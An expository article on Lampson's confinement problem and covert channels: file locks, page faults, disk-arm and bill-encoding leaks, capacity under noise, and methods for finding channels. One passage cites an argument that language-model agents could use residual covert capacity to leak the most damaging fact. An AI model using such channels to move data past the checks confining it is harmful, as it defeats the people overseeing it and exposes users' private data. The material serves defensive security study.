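# Lampson's confinement problem and covert channels as limits on sealed boundaries

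## Lampson's confinement problem

In computer security, the confinement problem is how to run a program so that it cannot transmit information to anyone except its caller. Butler Lampson, who worked at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, named the problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). The note, published in a computing journal, is three pages long and contains seven short examples and no theorem.

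The problem arose because people had begun to share computers. Lampson (2015) recalled in *Perspectives on Security* that security was easy until the early 1960s, because a user brought her data to the machine, controlled the machine while her job ran and took everything away afterwards. This changed with timesharing, which lets many users run programs on one computer at once. Each user still wanted a private machine, but users also wanted to share data and programs.

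In Lampson's 1973 note, a customer wants a service program to compute something from her private data, but the program belongs to someone else, who wants the data. If the service calculates income tax, for example, the customer has to give it her income figures because no program can compute the tax without them, and a stranger's program then holds those figures.

The service can harm the customer by computing her tax wrongly or by leaking her figures to its owner. Lampson saw no general technical remedy for wrong results short of certifying the program, but a wrong result at least gives the customer evidence for a claim. A leak usually leaves no evidence, because the program still computes the tax correctly and ends normally.

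Access control, the rules by which an operating system decides which program may read or change which data, does not prevent this. By 1973 designers could enforce such rules well enough to give a service access to only the few items it needed. Confinement concerns where data goes after a program has been allowed to read it. The service has permission to read the income figures, and a rule about who may open a file does not control the copy inside a program that has already opened it.

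Lampson wanted a method that would confine any program, including one whose code the customer had never seen. The method had to stop every confined program from leaking information, but not every program had to keep working under confinement. The system might well trap a program that tried to escape.

### Seven ways to leak

Lampson's examples, numbered 0 to 6, become progressively less obvious. In example 0 the service has memory, so it collects data and returns them when its owner calls it. In example 1 it writes the data into a permanent file in the owner's directory. In example 2 it writes them into a temporary file, which nobody can reasonably forbid it to create, and grants the owner access. The owner checks at suitable intervals and reads the data before the job ends and the file disappears. In example 3 the service sends a message to one of the owner's processes through the system's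 ordinary message facility.

In Lampson's fourth example, the service leaks data through its bill. The service's owner must get a copy, and the service can encode data in the amount charged. Lampson estimated that sufficiently restricting the bill's form would reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Eliminating the leak takes more far-reaching measures. If the owner pays for the computer time the service uses, the service can also encode data in the amount of time. Lampson's solution was to make the customer pay for it.

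The last two examples came from A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories. Example 5 uses the fact that some systems refuse to open a file for writing while another program has it open for reading. The service opens and closes a file for reading, and the owner, who is entitled to write to that file, receives a bit each time an attempt to open it for writing succeeds or fails. In example 6 the service varies its ratio of computing to input and output, or its rate of paging (moving blocks of memory to and from disk), and a program running at the same time observes how the whole system performs. Other users' work disturbs this signal, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code will still get the information through reliably if the service has any effect on the system, however small.

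### The changing sense of "covert"

Lampson sorted these leaks into storage, legitimate and covert channels. A storage channel runs through anything maintained by the supervisor (the core of the operating system) that the service can write and an unconfined program can read. Five of the seven examples, including the file lock, are storage channels. A legitimate channel is an output that the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill. He used "covert" only for paths that nobody intended for information transfer, and his one example is the effect on system load.

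The file lock doesn't fit this scheme well, since nobody designed locks to carry messages either, and later writers defined covert channels differently. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), written for companies that wanted US government approval for secure systems, lists five rival definitions, with Lampson's first. The file lock meets both a 1977 definition, which covers signals sent through variables that describe the state of a resource, and a 1983 definition, which covers signals sent through anything not normally regarded as a data object.

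The guide favours a 1990 definition that refers to a security policy: communication between two parties in a real system is covert if and only if the policy forbids all communication between them. Individual users must not be able to relax the policy. If each user can grant permissions as she chooses, a hostile program running on her behalf can release her data through ordinary files and messages. On this definition, the same physical effect can be covert under one policy and permitted under another. For example, a rule of complete separation forbids traffic in both directions between two programs, while a military rule may allow information to pass from a lower secrecy level to a higher one.

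In the settled usage that Millen describes in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, a covert channel is a path that carries information though it was not meant to. The term covers both storage channels and timing channels. In a storage channel, the sender changes some stored state that the receiver can read or test. In a timing channel, the sender changes how long something takes, and the receiver measures it. Millen joked that the field would understand its terms if it could work out the difference between the two, and the guide acknowledges that in theory there is no fundamental difference. What Lampson called a legitimate channel now comes under information hiding. The parties may communicate, but only about certain subjects, and the sender hides forbidden information in the permitted content, for instance in the two least significant bits of each pixel of a picture.

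Szefer (2019), in *Processor Architecture Security Part 2*, reserves "covert" for intentional communication. In a side channel, the "sender" is an unsuspecting victim and the receiver is the attacker. Both kinds of channel can use the same physical medium. If an honest program's running time depends on a secret key, an eavesdropper with a clock may learn something about the key, and a hostile service could vary its running time on purpose to send data. Lampson's service sends deliberately, which is harder to defend against because the service can choose its code, repeat itself and correct errors.

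### Rules for confinement

A confined program must first be memoryless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next. Lampson thought most systems of the time could enforce this easily. He then stated a rule that is sufficient to confine a memoryless program.

Under **total isolation**, a confined program makes no calls on any other program, where a call is any transfer of control that the program causes. Lampson judged this rule quite impractical. The program may not even ask the supervisor to open a file, because it could leak information through the file lock. Banning explicit requests is not enough, because a program also calls the supervisor implicitly through input and output, paging, and time-slicing (sharing the processor in short turns), and the load channel requires only these implicit calls. A program that followed the rule strictly could hardly run on a shared machine.

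Under the transitivity rule, if a confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, that program must also be confined. This works because confinement applies to a particular run and can extend to whatever that run calls. But nobody can confine the supervisor, so the customer has to trust it not to leak her data or help a confined program leak it.

To justify that trust, the supervisor must guard every channel. Lampson thought fairly straightforward techniques would be enough for storage. If someone tries to write to a file that a confined program is reading, the supervisor makes a copy and lets the confined program continue reading from it. The writer can then proceed without any sign that the file was in use. The main difficulty is identifying every kind of storage that the supervisor maintains.

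**Masking** is the rule that the caller, not the confined program, determines everything that goes into legitimate and covert channels. Suppose the tax service charges between $10.00 and $10.99. If the service sets the figure, it can choose among a hundred amounts, and its owner could have programmed it to encode the customer's income bracket in the cents. Under masking, the owner publishes a price list, say five dollars plus ten cents for each line of the return. The customer counts 52 lines and makes out the bill herself, for $10.20. The service can only accept or refuse it. The owner still learns the number of lines from the amount, but the customer knew she was disclosing that.

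Lampson admitted that letting the customer determine the bill seems absurd at first, but he pointed out that industrial purchasing already works this way. The buyer sends an order at a stated price, and the vendor can refuse it. A trusted intermediary could also compute the amount automatically from the vendor's specification. Lampson did not discuss the refusal itself, which can leak information. If the service decides after it has seen the data, its owner can learn one bit from whether it accepts or refuses. The decision therefore has to come before the data arrive, or from someone who never sees them.

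The scheme also requires that the customer can work out the price. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, imagines a billing routine in an old proprietary program that the owner cannot share and nobody can afford to rewrite. The customer can tell that a bill is roughly plausible but cannot check it to the cent. She therefore cannot mask the bill without losing the service, and the program can again encode a message in the cents.

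A customer can write a bill herself, but for covert channels such as system load, she can only specify what the program's effect should be, and the supervisor must make the effect conform. The supervisor might slow the program down, or generate spurious disk references so that the disk looks equally busy whatever the program is doing. Lampson called enforcement conceptually straightforward but warned that its cost might be high.

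He was much less confident about finding the channels. He wrote that the number of them in a supervisor is "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", and that a trustworthy supervisor has to enumerate and block them all. But he thought it unlikely that anyone would have a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. His own list consisted of his examples, which covered every possibility he had been able to think of, and he considered them sufficient for what he called a plausibility argument.

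Lampson could hold both views because blocking a channel and finding it are separate tasks. Once a channel is known, the supervisor can block it by applying the rules of masking and enforcement. Neither rule produces the list of channels, and if the supervisor misses even one, the service can still leak information through it. The note therefore shows that a designer can confine a program, with some overhead, if the list of channels is complete. For customers who don't want that overhead and will accept some leakage, Lampson suggested the less demanding alternative of bounding the capacity of the covert channels.

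### Bits, noise and capacity

Capacity is a term from information theory, which began with Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Shannon treated a message as one selection from a set of possible messages and considered its meaning irrelevant to the engineering problem. He measured the selection by a logarithm. A relay with two stable positions stores one bit, and ten relays, with 1,024 possible states, store ten. A bill that can take any of a hundred amounts can carry about 6.6 bits. The "tens of bits" that Lampson allowed for a restricted bill are significant, because 33 bits are enough to single out one person among eight billion.

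Counting possibilities is enough only when all of them are equally likely. The general measure is entropy, the average uncertainty about a message before it arrives. It is the sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*) over all possible messages, where *p* is the probability of each message. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. If one customer in a hundred has a medical condition, a yes-or-no report on whether a particular customer has it carries an average of only about 0.08 bits, because the receiver could nearly always have guessed the answer.

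Mutual information is the average number of bits that one variable, such as an observation, reveals about another, such as a secret. It equals the entropy of the secret before the observation minus the average entropy that remains afterwards. It is zero only when the two variables are statistically independent, meaning that observing one doesn't change the probabilities of the other's values.

Noise is whatever makes the received signal differ from the one sent. On a shared computer, it comes mostly from other people's programs. Suppose the service slows the system down to send a 1 and leaves it alone to send a 0, and sends each equally often. Suppose also that other programs cause the receiver to misread a fixed share of the signals at random.

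| Share of signals misread | Bits gained per signal | Signals needed per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 | about 2 |
| 40% | 0.029 | about 34 |
| 49% | 0.00029 | about 3,500 |
| 50% | 0 | no number suffices |

Capacity is the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably. In this example, no other way of using the two signals gives a higher rate, so the middle column also gives the capacity per signal. To approach capacity, the sender adds redundancy with an error-correcting code. The National Computer Security Center notes that the code removes the errors but lowers the rate.

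The fourth row illustrates Lampson's proviso about a non-zero effect. A receiver who misreads 49 signals in every 100 does only slightly better than chance, but at one signal a second he still gains about a bit an hour and can eventually receive the whole message. A defender can add noise to make the channel as slow as he likes, but noise closes the channel only when it makes the receiver's readings independent of what the service sent, which happens here at an error rate of 50%.

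A defender who slows a covert channel instead of closing it limits the number of bits that leak but not necessarily the damage they do, because Shannon's theory sets aside what messages mean. Schroeder de Witt argues that a sender able to reason about consequences will use whatever capacity remains to leak the most harmful fact available, such as whether a customer has a particular diagnosis, and that one bit may then do most of the harm. Reducing capacity still protects the customer when the harm is spread over many bits of a record, or when the remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most damaging fact.

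Schroeder de Witt presents this as a problem of learnt agents, such as those built on language models, arguing that nothing leads an ordinary program to favour one part of the data over another. This seems to overlook that an owner who knows which fact he wants can write the program to select it. In Lampson's case the owner supplied the service, so the objection applies to the customer of 1973 as well. A learnt agent, though, could find the damaging fact without anyone having named it beforehand.

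Looking back in 2015, Lampson summarized the difficulty as "Abstractions don't keep secrets." A program with defined inputs and outputs is an abstraction, but the machine that runs it takes time, draws power and gives off radiation, all of which can vary with the data inside. The designer of a confined program still has advantages that are rare elsewhere. People built the machine and can read its specification, and the supervisor can slow the program down, copy its files or pad its use of the disk. A living cell or an animal has no supervisor to mask what passes through its surface, yet some theories of agency define an agent by a boundary that information crosses only through perception and action. The difficulty of sealing a program raises the question of what it means for anything in the physical world to have a sealed boundary.

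## How a shared resource carries a signal

Two programs can exchange information even if neither is allowed to read anything the other writes, as long as they share something that one can affect and the other can observe, such as a lock, a block of memory or a disk. The file lock in Lampson's note is the simplest case because the receiver gets a yes or no and doesn't have to measure anything.

### Three files and one bit

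Systems lock files so that nobody reads a half-rewritten file. In Lampson's example, the service may read certain files that its owner may write to, and neither can open one of them while the other has it open.

Each of these files can serve as a true-or-false variable. One party sets the variable to true by opening the file and to false by closing it. The other party reads the variable by trying to open the same file. If the attempt is refused, the value is true. If the file opens, the value is false, and the reader closes the file again at once.

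One such variable cannot carry a message on its own. If the owner tests the file twice and gets a refusal both times, he can't tell whether the service has sent two 1s or is still sending the first, and the service can't detect whether he has looked. Lampson's protocol therefore uses three files. The data file holds the bit, the send clock shows that a bit is ready, and the receive clock shows that the owner has read it. All three start closed, and the service sends a 1 as follows.

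| Step | Who acts | Action | Data | Send clock | Receive clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Service | Opens the data file, then the send clock | open | open | closed |
| 2 | Owner | Finds the send clock in use, tries the data file, gets a refusal and notes a 1, then opens the receive clock | open | open | open |
| 3 | Service | Finds the receive clock in use and closes the send clock | open | closed | open |
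| 4 | Owner | Finds the send clock free and closes the receive clock | open | closed | closed |
| 5 | Service | Finds the receive clock free and starts on the next bit | open | closed | closed |

To send a 0, the service makes sure in step 1 that the data file is closed, so the owner's attempt to open it succeeds. Each party repeats its test until the file it is watching changes, so neither has to know how fast the other is running. If the supervisor suspends the owner's program for a minute, the service waits for a minute and no bit is lost. Opening a file can take several tries because the other party's test briefly holds it open, so Lampson's procedure for setting a variable to true loops until the file opens.

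Neither party breaks a rule, because the service opens files that it may read and the owner opens files that he may write to. Neither reads or writes any data, and the files can be empty. The supervisor checks every request and answers it correctly. The pattern of refusals is the message, and the supervisor has to issue those refusals for the lock to protect anyone's data.

The exchange in the table moves one bit, but most of the work is keeping the two programs synchronized. The programs can use one pair of clocks for several data files, so with eight files, each round would deliver eight bits. The National Computer Security Center calls this aggregation and warns that an analyst who examines channels one at a time may underestimate how much the system can leak.

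### Page faults on Multics

Engineers took longer to worry about signals that depend on timing. In *Timing Channels*, Van Vleck (1990) recalled explaining the security of Multics, a timesharing operating system, to Bob Mullen, a colleague at Honeywell, in about 1976. Van Vleck told Mullen that timing channels were unimportant because they were too slow, noisy and easily clogged to signal effectively.

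A few days later Mullen showed Van Vleck two running programs in a terminal room. One typed out whatever someone had typed into the other a few seconds earlier. They were running on a large Multics installation at MIT under an average load and communicating at the speed of a teletype. *Covert Channel Analysis* (Loepere, 1984), an internal bulletin of the Multics project, puts that speed at about 100 bits per second. The programs occasionally lost synchronization, and the receiver typed an X in place of a letter.

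Mullen's programs signalled through page faults. An operating system with paging keeps the blocks of memory, or pages, that programs are using in fast main memory and leaves the rest on disk. If a program needs a page that is not in main memory, a page fault occurs and the program waits while the system fetches the page. If two programs read the same file, they share one copy of each page in memory. Mullen's sender either read certain pages of a public library file or left them alone. The receiver then read the same pages and timed each read. A short wait meant that the page was already in memory, so the sender must have read it.

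When the receiver reads a page, it also brings that page into memory. This destroys the signal, so the programs need a different page for the next bit. A library file has a limited number of pages, but the National Computer Security Center describes how two programs can keep such a channel going indefinitely. They cycle through more pages than the system will hold in memory for them at once. If the system discards the least recently used page whenever it needs room, each page is back on disk by the time the programs return to it.

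Multics already had rules intended to prevent this kind of leak. A program working at a high secrecy level could read files at lower levels but could not write to them. This rule was meant to stop Trojan horses, useful programs with hidden code that steals data from whoever runs them. A Trojan horse that tried to write a secret into an unclassified file would cause an error. Mullen's sender caused no error because it only read a public file, which anyone could do, while the receiver read the same file and checked the clock.

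Van Vleck concluded from this that "any dynamically shared resource is a channel". If one program gets a different result because of something another program did, there is a channel between them. If one program's actions can make another wait, the second can observe the wait, and there is a timing channel. Mullen pointed out that programs could signal in the same way through their demand for the processor or the loading of a disk's cache, and that suitable codes would give comparable rates despite the system's countermeasures.

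Mullen's programs showed that the noise of a busy machine did not lower the channel's rate enough to matter. Van Vleck reports Mullen as saying that noise made no difference to the bandwidth, but this goes too far, since noise does lower a channel's capacity. The two men never measured the rate or counted the errors, and the account dates from some fourteen years later, so it is better evidence that the channel worked than of how well it worked.

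Loepere's bulletin rates paging less highly as a channel, describing it as very noisy, with a usable but low rate when the machine is lightly loaded and the programs use elaborate codes. But the bulletin describes a cruder method than Mullen's, in which the sender causes many page faults and the receiver detects that its own take longer. Every program on the machine adds noise to that measurement. Mullen's receiver checked particular pages, which other programs probably disturbed much less often.

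### What a channel needs

In both the file lock and page fault examples, the two programs depend on a common attribute, such as whether a file is open or whether a page is in memory. The sender can change this attribute, and the receiver can sense the change, directly or through its effect on something else. The programs also have some way of keeping in step, so that the receiver knows when one bit ends and the next begins.

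The attribute can be something that a user wouldn't recognize as data. Loepere describes a shared disk with room for one more record. The sender takes the last record to send a 1 or leaves it free to send a 0, and the receiver requests a record to see whether it gets one. According to the bulletin, the most common covert channels are of this type, where one program can exhaust a resource that the whole system shares. The National Computer Security Center describes the same method on systems that list their running programs in a table of fixed size. The receiver starts programs until the table is full, the sender either deletes one or doesn't, and the receiver tries to start another to find out which.

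A sender and receiver can keep in step by signalling in both directions, but they have other ways to do it under a policy that forbids all communication. They can agree on a timetable beforehand and send one bit at each appointed time. They can also mark the start of each group of bits within the message itself, as computer networks do with packets, and accept a somewhat lower rate. Military policies that let information pass upwards make synchronization easier, because the receiver, which runs at the lower secrecy level, can acknowledge each bit with an ordinary permitted message. The parties then need a covert path only from sender to receiver.

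A designer can close the channel by removing any one of the four conditions. Lampson's remedy for the file lock is to copy the file. The service can still open and close files, but its owner no longer gets a refusal and so has no signal to detect. For the full disk, Loepere suggests giving each program a fixed allowance, with the allowances totaling no more than the size of the disk. A program that uses up its own space then can't affect anyone else's.

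### Storage, timing and the disk arm

The standard definitions of storage and timing channels come from the US Defense Department's criteria for evaluating secure computers, known as the Orange Book. Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* defines a storage channel as one in which one process writes to a storage location, directly or indirectly, and another reads it. In a timing channel, the sender varies its own use of system resources to change the receiver's response time. The chapter also grades channels by their rate.

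By these definitions the file lock is a storage channel, because the service indirectly writes to the supervisor's record of open files and the service's owner indirectly reads that record. Mullen's channel is a timing channel, because the receiver could detect the pages only by how long they took to read. The National Computer Security Center adds that a timing channel is essentially memoryless, so the receiver has to sense the signal at once or lose it, whereas a sender can keep a disk full indefinitely. Mullen's channel only partly fits this description, because a page stays in memory for a while after the sender reads it. The sender has therefore stored information, which the receiver uses a clock to recover.

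The best-known difficult case is the disk-arm channel, which Millen credits to Marvin Schaefer. On a magnetic disk, an arm carries a head across circular tracks. If the disk served requests in order of arrival, the arm would move back and forth at random. Many systems therefore use the elevator method, in which the arm moves in one direction, serving each request when it reaches its track, then does the same on the way back. Some requests take longer, but the arm travels less overall and the disk completes more requests in a given time.

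The Digital Equipment Corporation patent *System and method for reducing storage channels in disk systems*, by Karger, Mason and colleagues, describes how a Trojan horse can send bits to a receiver through the movement of a disk arm. The receiver first requests track 55 and waits until the head arrives. The Trojan horse then requests track 53 to send a 0, or track 57 to send a 1. Immediately afterwards, the receiver requests tracks 52 and 58. If the arm is moving down to 53, it continues to 52 before turning round, so the request for 52 finishes first. If it is moving up to 57, the request for 58 finishes first. The receiver reads the bit from the order of the two replies.

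The patent calls this a storage channel, but the National Computer Security Center's guide lists the same procedure, with the same track numbers, under timing channels. It resembles a storage channel because the Trojan horse sets the direction of the arm, which is a stored state, and the receiver learns that state without a clock. But the signal also depends on timing, because the Trojan horse changes how long each of the receiver's requests takes, and the order of the replies shows only which took longer. In *Covert Channels II*, a lecture for students at the University of Texas, Young presents a version with different numbers and asks, "Is this a timing or storage channel? Neither? Both?"

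In *An analysis of covert timing channels* (1991), John Wray argued that some covert channels have aspects of both storage and timing channels. He proposed a new model of timing channels in which the receiver compares two clocks. A clock here is any series of events that the receiver can observe, and it need not show the time of day. The channel exists if the sender can make one clock run faster or slower relative to the other.

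Mullen's receiver used two clocks, the machine's real-time clock and the series of completed page reads. In the disk-arm channel, the two clocks are the replies from track 52 and track 58. Each reply arrives once per bit, and the sender controls which arrives first. A program can also make its own clock. In one of the National Computer Security Center's examples, a process continuously adds one to a counter in shared memory, and the receiver reads the counter before and after an operation to measure how long it took. Removing a program's access to the real-time clock therefore does not by itself close its timing channels.

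*Exploiting Page Faults for Covert Communication* (Swaminathan, 2025) describes an experiment in which the sender signals a bit by bringing one of two shared pages into memory and leaving the other on disk. The receiver starts two threads that each read one page, and observes which finishes last. The channel was slow, but its error rate could be kept under 4%. Swaminathan describes the method as working entirely without timers, although the two programs still use the system clock to start each bit at the same time.

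Wray's model also explains how one kind of channel can turn into the other. Suppose the service and its owner give up Lampson's two clock files and agree to send one bit every second. The data file works as before, but the owner now needs a clock to know when to test it, so by the National Computer Security Center's criteria the storage channel has become a timing channel. If the parties to a timing channel replace their timetable with stored signals, it becomes a storage channel. Whether a channel counts as storage or timing depends on how the two programs use a shared resource, so a designer who has dealt with a resource as a storage channel still has to check whether its timing leaks information. Wray offered a method for constructing a system's timing channels, to be used alongside the shared resource matrix, an existing method for finding storage channels.

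### Why efficient sharing creates channels

Sharing saves money because programs rarely need everything at once. When one program is idle, the system can give its share of the processor, memory or disk to another. The second program then runs faster or gets more space. If it can notice the difference, it learns that the first program was idle.

Suppose two programs take turns on a processor and each turn lasts up to 100 milliseconds. If the first program stops after 10 milliseconds, an efficient scheduler starts the second one 90 milliseconds early. This early start is the whole benefit of sharing the processor flexibly, but it also lets the first program send a signal. The first program can send a 1 by using its full turn and a 0 by stopping early, and the second reads the bit from how long it had to wait. According to the National Computer Security Center, the receiver can decode every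 bit correctly if nobody else is using the machine and the turns are a suitable length.

Van Vleck noted that to close this channel, the scheduler would have to allot turns in advance and leave the processor idle for the remaining 90 milliseconds. The second program would then get no signal. Closing the page-fault channel would also make the machine less efficient. The system saves a disk read when one program needs a page that another has already brought into memory. To hide this, the system would have to do extra bookkeeping and read pages it already has.

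Proctor and Neumann (1992) argued in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* that many covert channels in systems with several secrecy levels are inherent in how those systems allocate resources among the levels. Other allocation strategies would avoid those channels but be less efficient. One alternative is static allocation, which fixes each level's share in advance.

Closing the channel does not have to sacrifice all the arm movement that the elevator method saves, because the channel works only if the receiver can notice the order in which the disk serves requests. Karger and colleagues designed their system to hide that order from the programs that use the disk. The disk still serves requests in whatever order suits the arm, but the operating system holds back the replies and delivers them in a way that does not reveal the order. The arm travels no further than before, but a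 program can no longer continue as soon as its own data arrive. The National Computer Security Center notes that holding replies until the disk has finished a whole queue of requests leaves some of the disk's capacity unused.

Some channels have nothing to do with efficiency. The file lock, for example, exists to keep data consistent. Similarly, Unix does not let a program delete a directory that still contains files. A program at a high secrecy level can put a file in a directory or take it out, and a program at a lower level can find out which by trying to delete the directory. No other user can interfere, so every bit arrives correctly. Multics allowed such deletions and did not have this channel. Unix could have done the same, but programs written for it may rely on the restriction.

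The National Computer Security Center uses this contrast to separate two kinds of channel. A designer could in principle remove the first kind by changing the system's specification. The second kind, which the Center calls fundamental, appears under any specification as long as programs share hardware. The processor and the connection between processors and memory are both sources of fundamental channels. If two processors share that connection, each has to wait while the other uses it, so a program can time its own memory accesses to find out whether a program on the other processor is making any. Giving each processor a cache, a small fast memory of its own, reduces the waiting in ordinary use, but the channel remains because the two programs can deliberately fill their caches and keep competing for the connection.

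## Finding covert channels, and why a proof can miss them

Jonathan Millen first heard of covert channels at a meeting at MITRE, a US research organization that was building an experimental secure kernel (what Lampson called the "supervisor") for the PDP-11/45 minicomputer. Millen had just proved that the kernel satisfied the Bell-LaPadula model, a mathematical version of the military rules on secrecy levels. Lee Schiller, the kernel's designer, then explained how a program at a high level could signal to one at a lower level by using up the disk quota.

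The Bell-LaPadula model gives each program and file a secrecy level and does not let a program read from a higher level or write to a lower one. The kernel's record of disk use was not a file and had no level, so the proof, though correct for every access in the model, did not apply to Schiller's channel.

According to the National Computer Security Center, covert channels typically run through such internal variables, so an analyst has to search them as well as the files.

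### The shared resource matrix

Richard Kemmerer published the best-known method for finding covert channels in 1983. The analyst draws up a table called the shared resource matrix, with a row for each operation that programs can request and a column for each attribute that those operations read or change.

Suppose a kernel lets a secret program and a public program store up to 100 files between them, and each file fills one block of the disk. The analyst first lists the attributes: the contents of the files, the number of blocks in use, and an error code that shows whether each program's last request succeeded. The operations are creating, deleting and reading a file, and reading the error code.

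The analyst then marks each cell with an R if the operation reads the attribute and an M if it modifies it. To create a file, for example, the kernel reads the number of blocks in use. If there is room, it writes the file and adds one to that number. It sets the error code in either case.

| Operation | File contents | Blocks in use | Error code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a file | M | R, M | M |
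| Delete a file | M | M | |
| Read a file | R | (R) | |
| Read the error code | | (R) | R |

The analyst next adds indirect reads, shown as marks in brackets. An operation reads an attribute indirectly if it reads something else that the kernel set after checking that attribute. The error code depends on the number of blocks in use, so a program that reads the code also learns something about the number. Reading a file can reveal the same information, because a program can try to create a file and then look for it. Hiding the error code would therefore not close the channel. The analyst repeats this step until no new marks appear, which here takes one pass.

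Next, the analyst examines each column that contains both an R and an M. Kemmerer allowed four verdicts: the two programs are already allowed to communicate, the receiver learns nothing useful, the sender and receiver are the same program, or there is a potential channel. In the first column, the access rules let file contents pass only from the public program to the secret one, which is legal. The second column is a potential channel, because the secret program can change the number of blocks in use and the public program can detect the change. In the third, each program sees only its own error code.

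Finally, the analyst looks for a way to use the potential channel. Here the two programs can signal with the last free block, as in Loepere's example of the nearly full disk. Some potential channels fail at this stage. In Secure Xenix, a version of Unix, starting a process changes the system's table of open files, but only by increasing a counter in an existing entry. This can't fill the table, so a receiver watching for a full table gets no signal.

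The method does not require the analyst to assign secrecy levels to the kernel's variables, so it can pick up a quota that the Bell-LaPadula model leaves out. Millen recalls that people liked it because they could apply it using only a summary of the system's commands, although he did not recommend this. The National Computer Security Center's guide shows the risk by comparing a matrix of three Secure Xenix variables, built from the reference manuals, with an automated analysis of the source code. The matrix missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. The guide adds that the method applies to timing channels in principle but does not particularly help the analyst find them.

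### A rule that opened a channel

A designer could avoid the search if a single rule closed all storage channels at once. In 1975 Steven Lipner suggested that either of two existing rules would do this. Under one, the high-water mark, each new file gets the secrecy level of the most secret file its creator has read. A program that has read secret data can then create only secret files, which public programs can't open.

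Saltzer (1975), in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem*, pointed out that this rule can itself open a channel. On some systems a program can detect that a file exists even if it isn't allowed to read it. A confined program can then send a ten-bit message, a number below 1,024, by creating that many files. If it creates 613, any program at a lower level can count them and recover the message. The files can be empty, and the system gives each one the correct level.

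Lipner's other rule was the \*-property ("star property"), the part of the Bell-LaPadula model that forbids writing to a lower level. Saltzer thought it prevented programs from creating files that lower levels could detect. He wrote that it solved the confinement problem for storage channels wherever it was enforced, and proposed calling it the "confinement property". But Millen's kernel satisfied the Bell-LaPadula model, including this rule, and still leaked information through its disk quota. The rule closes such a channel only if the designer treats the quota as something a program can write to.

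### Channels that leak only together

An analyst who has found every path out of a system can still go wrong by measuring the paths separately. Browne (1994) built a small machine to show this in *An Entropy Conservation Law for Testing the Completeness of Covert Channel Analysis*. The machine has two secret inputs and three public outputs, each of which is 0 or 1. At each clock tick, it reads the inputs and produces random outputs whose probabilities depend on them.

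Whatever the inputs, each output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and any two outputs are equally likely to be 00, 01, 10 or 11. Someone who watches only one or two outputs therefore learns nothing about the inputs, and every channel that uses only one or two has zero capacity. The inputs affect only whether the three outputs contain an even or an odd number of 1s.

| Secret inputs | Chance of an even number of 1s |
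|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 3 in 14 (21%) |
| 0 and 1 | 13 in 18 (72%) |
| 1 and 0 | 1 in 4 (25%) |
| 1 and 1 | 1 in 8 (12.5%) |

If the inputs stay the same for long enough, someone who watches all three outputs can work out the inputs from how often the number of 1s is even. A sender who uses the second and fourth rows equally often conveys about 0.29 bits per tick.

A simpler machine leaks a whole bit each time. It tosses a coin for each of the first two outputs, then chooses the third to make the number of 1s even when the secret is 0 and odd when the secret is 1. If the coins give 1 and 0, for instance, the third output is 1 for a secret of 0, and 0 for a secret of 1. Anyone who sees all three outputs can read the secret, but someone who misses one learns nothing, because the missing output is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

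The National Computer Security Center suggests adding the rates of parallel channels to estimate their combined rate. For either machine the sum is zero, because the information lies in how the outputs relate to one another. The analyst could instead test all the outputs together, but this quickly becomes impractical. A system with 30 binary outputs has more than a billion possible output patterns, and the analyst would have to estimate how the secret affects the probability of each.

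Browne imagined two analysts who examine the three-output machine and find only channels with zero capacity. One lists many complicated channels, none of which involves the second output. The other lists far fewer channels, but they cover all three outputs. Browne considered the shorter list complete because its channels together reveal as much about the secret as the machine's entire output does.

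Browne's test checks whether a list of covert channels is complete. Suppose an observer already knows everything that the policy allows. If the list is complete, any remaining uncertainty about the system's output must come from the listed channels or from noise. The test requires a description of the system's whole output, so Browne recommended it only for designs that lend themselves to such a description.

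### False alarms and missed channels

Other methods search a program's text automatically. In information-flow analysis, a tool finds where each statement could move information. The statement "set *a* to *b*" moves information from *b* to *a*. The statement "if *v* is 1, set *w* to *b*, otherwise set *w* to *c*" also moves information from *v* to *w*, although it never copies *v*. For each flow, the tool records the condition that the receiving variable must be at least as secret as the source. A theorem prover then tries to prove these conditions, and any flow whose condition it cannot prove is a possible channel.

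This method doesn't miss any flow in the text it is applied to, but it reports many that can't happen. When analysts applied it to SCOMP, a secure computer made by Honeywell, 68 conditions remained unproved, and only 14 of them corresponded to covert channels. Another tool reported 117 illegal flows in a program of about 20 lines, and all but one were false. Millen says analysts called these false alarms "formal flows". They arise because the tool gives each variable a fixed level, while the level of a kernel variable may depend on which program is using it. The tool also ignores permission checks that would stop the flow when the program runs.

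An analyst can eliminate a false alarm by studying the code, but this takes time. Applying one method that considered the code's meaning to Secure Xenix took two programmer-years. A missed channel is worse, because nothing prompts anyone to look for it. Most early tools analysed a formal specification, and the SCOMP analysts found that a significant amount of the finished code had no counterpart in their specification, including code for debugging, auditing and monitoring performance. The developers considered this code irrelevant to the security policy, but its variables could still have served as storage channels.

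In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference, which doesn't require a list of channels. Program X does not interfere with program Y if deleting every input from X would leave Y's outputs unchanged, whatever the programs' inputs were. If the system never acts at random, this also rules out leaks through combinations of outputs, since none of Y's outputs changes.

The National Computer Security Center's guide lists avoiding false alarms as an advantage of noninterference. Millen, who contributed to the guide, was less positive in his later account. An analyst applying the definition to a real system has to specify which parts of the system's state each program can see, and Millen warned that anyone who failed to find the best specification "ended up with formal flows again". The definition also applies to an abstract machine, and the analyst chooses which outputs that machine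 has. If those outputs are only data and error messages, a proof of noninterference does not rule out a channel that depends on how long the answers take.

### Testing processors

Processors have the same problem on a larger scale. Their makers publish what each instruction does but keep secret much of the internal design that makes the instructions fast. Murali, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of methods that test hardware with automatically generated inputs, that leaks through this internal design are not bugs in the usual sense. A processor can follow its published specification exactly and still leak, just as Millen's kernel satisfied its model.

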